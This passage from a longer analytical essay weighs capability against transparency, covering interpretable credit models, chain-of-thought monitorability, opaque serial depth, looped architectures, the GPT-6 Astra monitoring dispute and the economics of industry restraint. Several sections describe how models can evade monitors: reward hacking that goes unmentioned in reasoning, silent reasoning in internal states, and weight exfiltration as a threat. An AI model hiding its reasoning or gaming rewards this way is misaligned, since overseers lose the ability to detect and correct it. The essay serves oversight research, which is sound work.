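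Differential privacy is likely to reduce what a model knows about rare subjects, because it weakens what the model learns from only a few examples. The model will still learn about a common illness, which appears in many documents. A rare illness may appear in only a handful, and the training method limits what the model learns from them whether they contain medical facts or somebody's secrets.

In lending, a simpler model may most hurt people with short or patchy credit records. Albanesi and Vamossy found that their complex model improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. They present this as contradicting Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), which found that credit models, including machine-learning ones, perform worse for low-income and minority applicants. Both findings can be true, because a complex model might improve predictions most for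 one group and still be least accurate for that group. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) cites a related proof that, in general, some more complex model will be both fairer and more accurate than a simple one.

Kanziga and colleagues looked for this kind of unevenness in survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. They predicted who had a bank account, as a stand-in for who might get a loan. Their system starts with a readable estimate p and adds a correction c from boosted trees. They measure how readable each prediction is with the ratio

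ρ = p / (p + |c|),

and count a prediction as opaque if ρ is below 0.7. The correction raised the average AUC by only 0.015 over the readable model. But rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get an opaque prediction, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling. A rule against opaque corrections would therefore change the method most for people who already have the least access to banks.

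Part of that gap may come from how the ratio is calculated. With a correction of 0.03, someone with a readable estimate of 0.6 has a ratio of 0.95, while someone with an estimate of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.63 and counts as opaque. People who are unlikely to have a bank account get low estimates, so they can count as opaque even if their correction is no larger than anyone else's. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio favours high estimates. The result is a good reason to check losses group by group, but it doesn't establish that the opaque part helps poorer people more.

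### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can compare only systems that somebody has built, so if no company makes an assistant that warns people about coeliac tests, no benchmark score falls. Rudin gives the real example of BreezoMeter, which sold air-quality predictions from a secret model and, she accepts, might never have developed them if the law had required transparency. That isn't an obvious loss, though, because during the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed BreezoMeter's rating of the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars.

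Benchmarks can also overstate how much accuracy is lost by using readable models, because they hold the data fixed. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same dataset. But interpreting the readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions far more than changing the method did.

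Cynthia Rudin has proposed that any organisation introducing a black-box model should have to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. This rule would produce comparisons for products that people use, and a regulator could ask for separate results for each group. It would not measure the usefulness lost when a product is never built.

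## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to give checkable answers and measured how much accuracy it lost. Developers mostly leave alone the text a model writes before its answer. That text is readable because of how developers currently build and train models, so keeping it readable means rejecting some other methods.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

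Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens and passes each one up through a stack of layers. A layer can use what the layers below it computed about earlier tokens, but not what the layers above it computed. At the top, the model chooses the next token, which then enters at the bottom and goes up through the same layers.

The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing. Suppose a model has to follow a trail of numbered boxes, each containing the number of the next, and can follow one link per layer. A model with 60 layers has to stop after 60 boxes. But if it writes down the number it has reached, it can start again from there with all 60 layers, and it can repeat this for thousands of boxes.

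The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, bases much of its safety argument on the claim that the chain of thought serves as a transformer's working memory, so any sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through it. The worst harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's computers, would probably take long planning, so some of the planning should show up in the text. Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. This helps a monitor too, but Korbak and colleagues consider it less dependable than reasoning the model has to write out.

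They acknowledge several gaps in the argument. A model could come to use words in ways that people can't decode, although training on human writing makes this less likely. It could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest inside its layers. Some dangerous acts may also need little reasoning. For example, an agent with access to a hospital's records could delete them with one command.

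Recurrent depth reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning. If the 60-layer model runs all its layers ten times before choosing a token, it can follow 600 boxes without writing anything. Latent reasoning in its fullest form removes the need altogether, because the model feeds its final internal state, a long list of numbers, back into its first layer in place of a word.

Letting a model reason in its internal states instead of in text is attractive because those states can hold far more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536. A model that has to write out its reasoning loses most of that information at every token, including whatever it was unsure about.

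### Counting the steps between readable points

To compare model designs, researchers need a measure of how much reasoning each one can do without writing it out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) takes one from the theory of computation. The measure is the length of the longest path through the model when it is represented as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

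Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes three, so the measure counts three. In general, for a model that computes a function f,

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (the longest path through C).

The definition excludes circuits far larger than the model, because otherwise a huge lookup table could make any model look shallow. Opaque serial depth is the largest depth, measured this way, between two points that people can read. In an ordinary reasoning model, each written token is a readable point, so the measure covers only one pass through the model, however long the chain of thought is.

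It is usually impossible to find the smallest circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. Their simplest example is a network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first middle layer takes two steps, multiplying the input by a weight and then applying a simple function. Each unit in the second takes four, multiplying its four inputs by weights (one step), adding the results in pairs (two) and applying the function (one). The output takes three, since it only multiplies and adds. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

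If the network runs its second middle layer ten times, its depth becomes 2 + (10 × 4) + 3 = 45, but its number of weights stays the same.

For full-sized models there is a convenient approximation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed a version of the measure at Redwood Research, and the Redwood Research web page on it puts the depth of a standard transformer at roughly

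layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17),

where width is the number of values in the internal state, context is the number of tokens the model can read at once, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. The table applies this to five invented models.

| Design | Layers passed through between readable points | Opaque serial depth |
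|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 | 4,920 |
| 120 layers, run once | 120 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 120 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, run 20 times | 1,200 | 98,400 |
| 60 layers, feeding back its internal state for 1,000 steps | 60,000 | 4,920,000 |

Making a model larger in the ordinary way adds very little depth. Doubling the width to 8,192 adds four steps per layer, or about 5%, and doubling the context adds one. Google's largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bounds it is only 2.6 times as deep (11,662 steps against 4,490). A loop multiplies the total number of steps, and a developer can add one without adding any weights.

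The step count depends heavily on the counting rule. For GPT-3, Fabien Roger estimated about 400 steps in a single pass, whereas Redwood's formula gives about 8,000. A limit of 100,000 steps would therefore be about twenty times stricter under Redwood's rule than under Roger's.

The measure also depends on which points count as readable. Redwood Research counts text as readable if it comes from a model that first learned to predict human writing and nobody has added new symbols or changed what kind of data the tokens represent. Later training that garbles the text doesn't affect the score, so a model whose chain of thought had turned into gibberish would score the same as one that wrote plain English. The measure therefore can't replace tests of whether people can follow the reasoning, but a developer can calculate it from a design before training the model.

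By this count, no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 steps, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Two recent Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are unusually deep for their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi's depth somewhat concerning because it comes from parts that carry a running state from token to token. They attribute DeepSeek's depth to a flaw in their own definition, which counts long chains of trivial calculations as substantial reasoning.

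### What developers give up by avoiding loops

Looping lets a small model reason about as well as a larger one. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, tested this at Meta with models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. With the same amount of training computation, a looped model with 1.3 billion weights, of which it used 0.3 billion at a time, matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion weights on reasoning tests.

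The gain shrinks with each loop. If a model with N weights runs a block of N_loop weights R times, Chen and colleagues at Meta found that it performs like a model with

N + κ₁N_loop(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

weights, where κ₁ sets the most that looping can ever add and κ₂ sets how quickly the model approaches that limit. If κ₂ were 2, running the block twice would deliver 39% of the possible gain, four times 78%, and eight times 97%. They fitted the formula to models with up to eight loops, and it then predicted the results for 16 much better than a formula in which every loop adds the same amount.

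This is mildly reassuring for people who fear that companies will keep adding loops. But Chen and colleagues at Meta also found that models with more experts to choose from have a higher limit and need more loops to reach it. Many leading models are of this type, so more loops may be worthwhile for them than for simpler designs.

Loops save memory but not computation. Suppose a model uses a billion weights per token, 800 million of them in the looped block. Running the block four times takes as much computation as using 1 + (3 × 0.8) = 3.4 billion weights once. In Meta's comparison, the looped model was half the size but needed more computation to run.

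Meta's figures cast doubt on a popular account of the benefit, Kahn's report that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Kahn names no study. On Meta's figures, a developer that gave up loops could get similar reasoning by training the larger model on the same budget and using about twice the memory. The extra memory would be a serious drawback on a phone, where memory is scarce, and a smaller one in a data centre.

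Other results are more mixed. A recursive model with a billion weights, trained for about $1,500, did about as well on reasoning tests as open models with two to seven billion. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), which cites that result, describes controlled comparisons in ordinary pre-training as less clear. *Parcae* (2026) trained models with 140 million and 370 million weights on fixed budgets of computation. As the budget grew, increasing the loops and the training data together worked best. Adding loops only when the model ran also helped, but the gains levelled off.

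All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the experiments on them mostly test looping, the milder technique. There is much less evidence on how much a large model would gain by replacing its written reasoning entirely.

Opacity can also be commercially useful. Kahn points out that hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to distil the model, meaning to train a cheaper one on its outputs. American companies have accused Chinese competitors of training on their models' chains of thought. A company that keeps its model's reasoning in text also has to protect that text.

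### The monitorability tax

Even without loops, a bigger model can leave more of its reasoning unwritten, because it does more computation for every token it writes. A developer can therefore keep more of the reasoning visible by using a smaller model and letting it think for longer. In December 2025 OpenAI measured the downside of this approach, which it called a monitorability tax.

OpenAI trained a family of models using amounts of pre-training computation that varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how well a monitor could judge the models when they were equally capable. Across 24 test environments, the monitor had to work out what a model had done, such as whether it had used a hint or exploited a flaw in a test.

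The score is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

A small model at high reasoning effort could generally match a large one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation. A model does about two operations per weight for each token it writes, so a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights would do 200 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a model with 20 billion weights needed 8,000 tokens to reach the same answer, it would do 320 trillion operations, or 60% more, and the monitor would have eight times as much text to read.

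A developer could instead use that extra 60% of computation to let the large model think for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the small one. Choosing the small model therefore means losing a little capability as well as using more computation. OpenAI described this as trading slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability, and said developers might have to accept the trade as the stakes rise.

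This looks like a much better tradeoff than Kirchner and colleagues', in which the model lost 20 points of accuracy when they trained it to be checkable. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. OpenAI also measured capability on tasks close to those in training, where a small model is least likely to do badly. And it didn't count the delay customers notice when a model writes 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

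OpenAI also improved the monitor's judgements by asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint, and letting the monitor read the reasoning that came before the reply. This helped especially when the model had originally done little reasoning. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less. An auditor could limit the extra work by using the method only on the few cases that look suspicious.

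### Leaving the chain of thought out of training

A readable chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if training hasn't taught the model to make its reasoning look good. If a developer penalises every chain of thought that mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it. Several developers have therefore tried to base rewards only on the result.

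In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) explained that OpenAI had followed this rule since its first reasoning model. It even hid that model's chain of thought from users, mainly because text shown to the public would eventually have to meet the same standards as any other product. This kept the reasoning more useful to OpenAI's own staff, but users, who might have reported problems, couldn't read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* made no recommendation on whether to show the text, because of the same conflict.

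A developer that never grades a model's reasoning can't directly train it to reason briefly, use valid steps or avoid bad ideas. Korbak and colleagues thought some training of this kind could plausibly make models considerably safer, and they warned against protecting the chain of thought unconditionally. They said a developer might reasonably use such training if it made a model much better behaved and only a little harder to monitor.

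Developers have also broken the rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. Anthropic had a similar accident. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests this may be why Anthropic's Claude models long had more control over their reasoning text than OpenAI's did.

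A small experiment at Google shows that a model's reasoning can become less revealing when the grading can see it during training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a training run, separate from any released model, in which the grading could see the model's thoughts. The researchers looked for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. In a similar run where the grading couldn't see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

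OpenAI's finding doesn't contradict Google's, because OpenAI studied accidental grading in some runs, while Google studied a run with direct pressure throughout. The amount of pressure probably matters a lot, and nobody has established a safe level.

The rule is also becoming harder to follow. As Pachocki points out, a modern agent writes to people, other agents and software in the middle of its reasoning. A developer has to supervise many of those messages, and if the model learns to word them carefully, it may start to word its private reasoning more carefully too.

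### Recurrent depth in Astra

In the first days of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which set off the argument over red lines. Within hours, Pachocki replied that the depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, he meant the "depth of the computation graph".

That reassured several critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, welcomed what he now took to be a minor increase. If GPT-4 were as deep as the 120-layer model in the table, Astra's depth would be at most 19,680, a little more than that of the deepest open model and a small fraction of what latent reasoning allows.

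Still, depth has grown so slowly that Redwood Research equates a doubling with years of ordinary progress. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's layer count, so outsiders can't convert Pachocki's ratio into a number of steps.

On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People have since disagreed about why. Tomek Korbak, who had co-led the 2025 position paper and was now at OpenAI, attributed the change to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to any direct training on the chain of thought. Pachocki's explanation in *An Alien Mind* also left out architecture. He blamed the blurring of private and supervised text, the models' growing skill at managing their own reasoning, and improvements in pre-training that let them do more without writing out their reasoning.

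*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline was too large for capability to explain all of it. One piece of evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. The author would have expected five to nine minutes from Astra's general ability. However, the Institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt was also alarmed that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems without written reasoning.

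Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. That seems fair, since Astra had both a new architecture and better training, and comparing it with Sol can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them would require training two models that differ only in their loops, which outsiders can't do at that scale.

The two explanations also overlap. Looped models predict text better than ordinary models with the same number of weights, and models that predict better tend to do more silent reasoning. A loop could therefore make a model harder to monitor both by adding depth and by making it more capable. Attributing the whole effect to capability would miss that some of the capability came from the loop.

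If loops caused most of the loss in readability, OpenAI could recover much of it by building the next model without them, and Meta's results suggest that the sacrifice in capability would be moderate. Removing the loops would help only a little if better pre-training was the main cause.

### What OpenAI found in November

In March, OpenAI tested how often 13 reasoning models obeyed instructions about what their reasoning text should look like, and the scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. On 10 November, an OpenAI study by Pachocki and colleagues linked this kind of control to reinforcement learning and training on other models' writing. The study linked solving problems without writing out the reasoning to better pre-training and some architectural changes.

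The November findings partly support both sides of the Astra dispute. OpenAI's own researchers now list architecture among the general causes, but that doesn't show how much of Astra's decline came from its loops.

The study also makes OpenAI's earlier findings about reinforcement learning less reassuring. In December 2025 the company followed two large training runs and found that they didn't materially reduce monitorability. The results are compatible, since a model can gain control over its reasoning text without using that control. But OpenAI had warned that it had followed only two runs and that much larger ones might be different.

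Some of the four causes would be harder to give up than others. A developer can avoid loops but would need more memory. It can also filter other models' writing out of its training data, though it would lose a cheap source of examples. Cutting back on reinforcement learning would remove much of what makes a reasoning model good at its job, and better pre-training would be the hardest to give up. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its own models' silent reasoning grows as the models get better at predicting text.

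Like OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute has seen a decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Institute's pre-release tests of models, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected in May.

### Reading internal states

Developers might avoid the tradeoff between capability and auditability by letting models reason in numbers and learning to read those numbers. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that developers train on a model's internal activity. He described this as work in progress and gave no results.

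A tool that could reliably read the model's state after each loop would lower the count of opaque steps. Running the 60-layer model from the table ten times gives a depth of 49,200. With such a tool, the longest unreadable stretch would be a single loop, and the depth would fall back to 4,920. The developer could then keep the loops and their benefits.

Whether a model's reasoning is readable depends on what counts as reading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a practical test of whether people can answer questions about the reasoning from the model's internal state alone, even when someone is deliberately looking for questions they can't answer. Redwood Research is stricter. If a developer trains a second model to translate internal states into English and rewards it for packing in as much information as possible, Redwood doesn't count the result as readable, because that training could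 give ordinary words meanings that only another model can decode.

The practical test is closer to what an auditor needs, which is answers, regardless of where the text came from. But it requires a finished model and ingenious questioners. A developer has to choose an architecture before having either, so Redwood's stricter rule is safer for that decision.

### Training for informative reasoning

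Another approach keeps the text and tries to make it more revealing. The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar describe rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information. If C is the chain of thought and Y is the output, then for a given question

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

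Suppose a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a loan, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about the decision. If the model's reasoning always makes the decision obvious, the reader gains the whole bit. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the decision 90% of the time, the gain is about 0.53 bits, and if it is irrelevant, the gain is zero.

The method improved three models that had become harder to monitor, one because its reasoning had been shortened, one because it had been trained against a monitor, and one because it had been trained further on artificial documents. The method also helped models with undamaged reasoning. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the chain of thought, which also had more influence on the final answer. The greater influence is encouraging because a chain of thought that the model doesn't use is poor evidence of why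 it acted.

But a text can be informative about an answer without giving the reasons for it. If the loan model wrote only "I will refuse" before refusing, the reader would gain the full bit of information about the decision but learn nothing about whether it was fair. An investigator asking why an agent sent a false tip to the police already knows that it sent one, so a text that only predicts the tip would not help. The reward works only if the output contains the facts people care about, or if a further test checks that the reasoning covers them.

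The method also breaks a literal reading of the rule against training on the chain of thought. The reason for the rule doesn't fully apply, because Google's run put pressure on what the thoughts said, while this method's reward rises when the thoughts reveal more about the output. A leading model would be a harder test than the models tried so far, because it would also go through long reinforcement learning that rewards results whether or not the reasoning explains them.

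## Whether restraint survives competition

A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable must compete with rivals that may not, as must a company that stores less data about its users. Google's readable topics failed partly because advertisers could keep using cookies, and Meta returned to face matching once it had a version it could defend. How long restraint lasts depends on what a company loses by holding back alone and whether it can tell what its rivals are doing.

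### Two companies and a better, opaque design

Suppose two companies sell AI assistants whose reasoning people can read. They share the market equally, and each earns $500 million a year. Either could switch to an opaque design that works better. A company that switches alone takes customers worth $150 million a year from the other. But each opaque assistant on the market costs each company $60 million a year. When an opaque assistant does damage that nobody can explain, customers trust all assistants less and governments tighten the rules for everyone.

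| Yearly earnings, $ million | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A 500, B 500 | A 290, B 590 |
| A goes opaque | A 590, B 290 | A 380, B 380 |

A earns $90 million more by switching, whether B switches or stays readable, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies therefore switch and end up with $380 million each, instead of the $500 million each would earn if both stayed readable.

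Let s be the value of the customers a company gains by switching (or keeps, if its rival has already switched). Let d be the damage its own opaque assistant does to its earnings, and p the extra amount buyers would pay it for a readable one. The company stays readable if

s < d + p.

In the table, s is 150, d is 60 and p is zero, so restraint does not hold. If hospitals and banks paid each company an extra $100 million a year for a readable assistant, neither company would want to switch alone, because it would earn $590 million instead of $600 million. Restraint would also hold if the opaque design were only slightly better and attracted customers worth $50 million, because switching alone would then bring in $490 million instead of $500 million.

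Even when neither condition holds, the companies can keep each other in line if breaches are visible. Suppose each promises to stay readable for as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains $90 million a year until its rival notices and switches too. After that, it earns $120 million a year less than it would have under mutual restraint. If the company values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, and its rival takes T years to notice, keeping the promise pays when

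δ^T > 90 / (90 + 120) ≈ 0.43.

A company that values next year's dollar at 80 cents will keep the promise if its rival would notice cheating within three years (0.8³ is 0.51), but not if the rival would take four (0.8⁴ is 0.41). A company that expects the next year of AI development to decide the race may care much less about later years. If it values next year's dollar at 40 cents, it gains by cheating even if its rival finds out after a year.

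The arrangement can also end if B wrongly believes that A has switched, because B will then switch too. Jakub Pachocki seems to have had this risk in mind when reports about Astra's design appeared. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), he warned against a race toward AI systems that can't be monitored, and feared that confused reporting would start one.

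The game counts only the companies' money, not what users gain from a better assistant or the harm an opaque one might do to people who never bought it. An outcome that suits both companies could therefore still be bad for everyone else. The game also has only two players. With ten companies, one that switches can attract customers from nine rivals, and monitoring them all is harder.

### When a rule binds everyone

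A law that binds every competitor at once can remove the advantage any one of them would gain by switching alone. The best-studied example is the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Compared with similar American firms, EU firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The researchers estimate that firms would respond the same way if data became 20% more expensive. So firms hold less data when their competitors have to as well. But the records measure only amounts of data and computing, so they can't show whether firms deleted sensitive profiles or old backups. A firm that moved its files to another provider would also look the same in these records as one that had erased them.

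Some of the restraint faded quickly. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites that load software from outside companies for advertising, audience measurement and other purposes. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but the sites were still using fewer advertising companies, the category that regulators watched most closely. This pattern fits the game, in which firms have little reason to hold back once they no longer expect to be caught. Sites may also have added companies back as they worked out how to use them lawfully.

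The study measures how many companies each site worked with, not how much data it shared with them. A site that dropped five small advertising firms and kept Google might have shared almost as much about its visitors as before. Sites were more likely to drop small firms, so concentration among these companies rose by 17% at first.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimate that in the long run users lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

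These figures are less certain than the cloud results. The law affected much of the store at once, so the researchers had no clearly unaffected apps to compare against, and Google was also changing its own rules for developers in those years. Their measure of users' benefit leaves out privacy, so if an app that secretly sold people's locations closed down, the model would count only the loss of the app. Still, a rule that binds everyone can last even if it does more harm than good, and this study is a good reason to check whether it does.

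Apple imposed a similar restraint on other companies without a law. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. Apple controlled the store, so no iPhone app could gain an advantage by skipping the request.

*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), by Aridor, Che and colleagues, compares online shops that relied heavily on Meta's advertising with shops that relied on it less. People became much less likely to click on Meta advertisements aimed at probable buyers, and the shops that relied heavily on Meta lost revenue relative to the others. Some of that revenue may have gone to the other shops, since a customer who never saw one shop's advertisement could buy from its competitor. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which shops lost ground than of how much all shops lost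 in total.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on Meta's own advertising system, with and without data from outside Meta's apps. Without the data, a typical advertiser paid about a third more to win each new customer. Random assignment makes this result more reliable than a comparison between shops, but the experiments measure the effect of one advertiser losing the data while its rivals keep theirs. That effect is close to s in the game. If every advertiser lost the data together, they might all bid less for advertisements, which would lower the price.

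App developers seem to have adapted. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem*, found no sign that developers abandoned the iPhone, though they changed the outside software they built into their apps. Few studies look for benefits to users, but *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023), by Bian, Pagel and colleagues, does. After Apple introduced the tracking prompt, complaints about financial fraud fell more in parts of the US where more people had iPhones. This is one of several possible benefits, and attributing it to the prompt assumes that nothing else changed differently in those areas.

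A private company that enforces restraint on others may also do so in a way that favors its own interests. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the prompt. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to how Apple pursued it, partly because other companies' apps often had to ask users for consent twice.

### Apple's late assistant

Apple has also restrained its own products. In June 2024 it announced a version of its assistant, Siri, that would draw on a user's messages, emails and calendar. Models on the phone would handle simpler requests and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to keep no user data after replying and whose software outside researchers can inspect. Apple postponed the new Siri in March 2025 and still hadn't released it at the start of 2026.

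Privacy rules may have slowed Apple's AI work, but other problems would have delayed it anyway. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that some Apple employees found the rules a serious obstacle, because they couldn't use customers' data as freely as rivals did and had to rely on licensed and artificial data. The New York Times reported that Apple's finance chief had cut back a planned increase in spending on AI chips. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the first version of the new Siri wasn't reliable enough and that the company had to move to a different design.

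The closest thing to a test came in January 2026, when Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. The companies said Apple's AI features would still run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. Apple replaced the model but kept its restrictions on where users' data goes, which suggests the weak model was a bigger obstacle than the restrictions.

Apple's deal with Google doesn't show that restraint in training was harmless. Google trains on some of its users' chats, so Apple may be paying for the results of practices it wouldn't adopt itself. Apple can maintain this kind of restraint because Google doesn't share it, an arrangement that wouldn't work across the whole industry.

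Apple's lateness doesn't seem to have hurt it much. Its iPhone revenue reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, before it had released the new Siri. People choose a phone for many reasons, so s was probably small. OpenAI and Anthropic have no phone business to protect them if their models fall behind.

### How much readable reasoning would cost a company

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, September 2025) describes preserving readable reasoning as a coordination problem like the one in the game. Every developer might be better off if all kept their models' reasoning readable, but each might give that up for fear of losing to the others.

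The recommended remedy depends on the size of the monitorability tax and how it compares with the benefit to society. If the tax is low, developers could simply promise each other to accept it. If it is higher, a government could require readable reasoning or refuse to buy models without it. Either would raise p in the game. If developers might then move abroad or lose to foreign rivals, governments would need an international agreement.

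Nobody knows how large the tax will be. OpenAI's measurements with smaller models are little help in estimating what a company could save by replacing written reasoning completely. Delaney, Guest and Araujo asked an informal group of technical safety researchers about this. The median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient as written reasoning by the time AI reached human-level ability in every domain, though the guesses varied enormously.

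One of the three thought that neuralese would probably win if it were more than about three times as efficient. If so, a voluntary agreement might keep developers from using a few loops, which saved about half the memory in Meta's experiments, but not from using the full technique.

The same author worried that an agreement might hold for a few years and then break. By then, companies would have far more computing power and could apply it all at once to the newly permitted designs. Capabilities might jump just as people lost the ability to read the models' reasoning. This is a serious objection to a fragile agreement, though it also applies to most other ways of slowing a technology down.

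### Norms, promises and bans

Developers had agreed on some norms before Astra. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked them to consider monitorability in development decisions. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, went further in a brief with the same title. It recommended that developers publish tests of monitorability and use the results to guide their choices of data, algorithms and architecture. It also recommended that they preferably not train a model's reasoning to "look nice". For architecture, it recommended preferring designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, at least until interpretability can provide similar insight.

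Both preferences apply only "all else equal", so the brief lets other considerations override them. For example, a developer might decide that grading a model's reasoning makes the model safer overall. This flexibility is sensible for research, but it makes the preferences weak as promises between rivals. When OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth eight months later, nobody could point to a numerical limit in the brief that it had exceeded.

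Some OpenAI employees responded to the Astra dispute by asking for firmer commitments. Tomek Korbak wanted the leading companies to promise never to train a large model whose reasoning nobody could monitor. Jasmine Wang called for a multi-company standard for avoiding neuralese, and Micah Carroll called for shared bounds on monitorability. Pachocki went furthest, proposing widely mandatory safety commitments enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

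OpenAI made a vaguer promise in the document it published with Astra. It said it wouldn't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is aligned. It didn't name the limit, so a rival can't tell when OpenAI has reached it.

Contributors to an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, disagree about what a firmer promise should cover. The opening proposal is that it should cover results. Companies would use a model internally only if it failed to carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after serious attempts to elicit that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tool the company uses in practice. If a model didn't pass, the company could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor, so the rule wouldn't favour text for its own sake.

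A critic replied that this would start the argument at the worst possible time, because by the time a company runs the test, it has spent a great deal of money on the model and its staff badly want to release it. They would dispute how hard the testers should have pushed the model, or patch it with a little more training. The test would also cover only the kinds of sabotage that someone had thought of.

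The critic preferred a promise not to train neuralese models at all, because the evidence against a new architecture might arrive too late. Suppose ordinary models can silently do tasks that take a person 10 minutes, and that this time doubles with each generation. If a new architecture made it triple instead, the first such model would manage 30 minutes and an ordinary one 20, a gap that people could attribute to better training. After four generations, the new design would manage 810 minutes and the ordinary one 160, but by then the company would have built everything around the new design.

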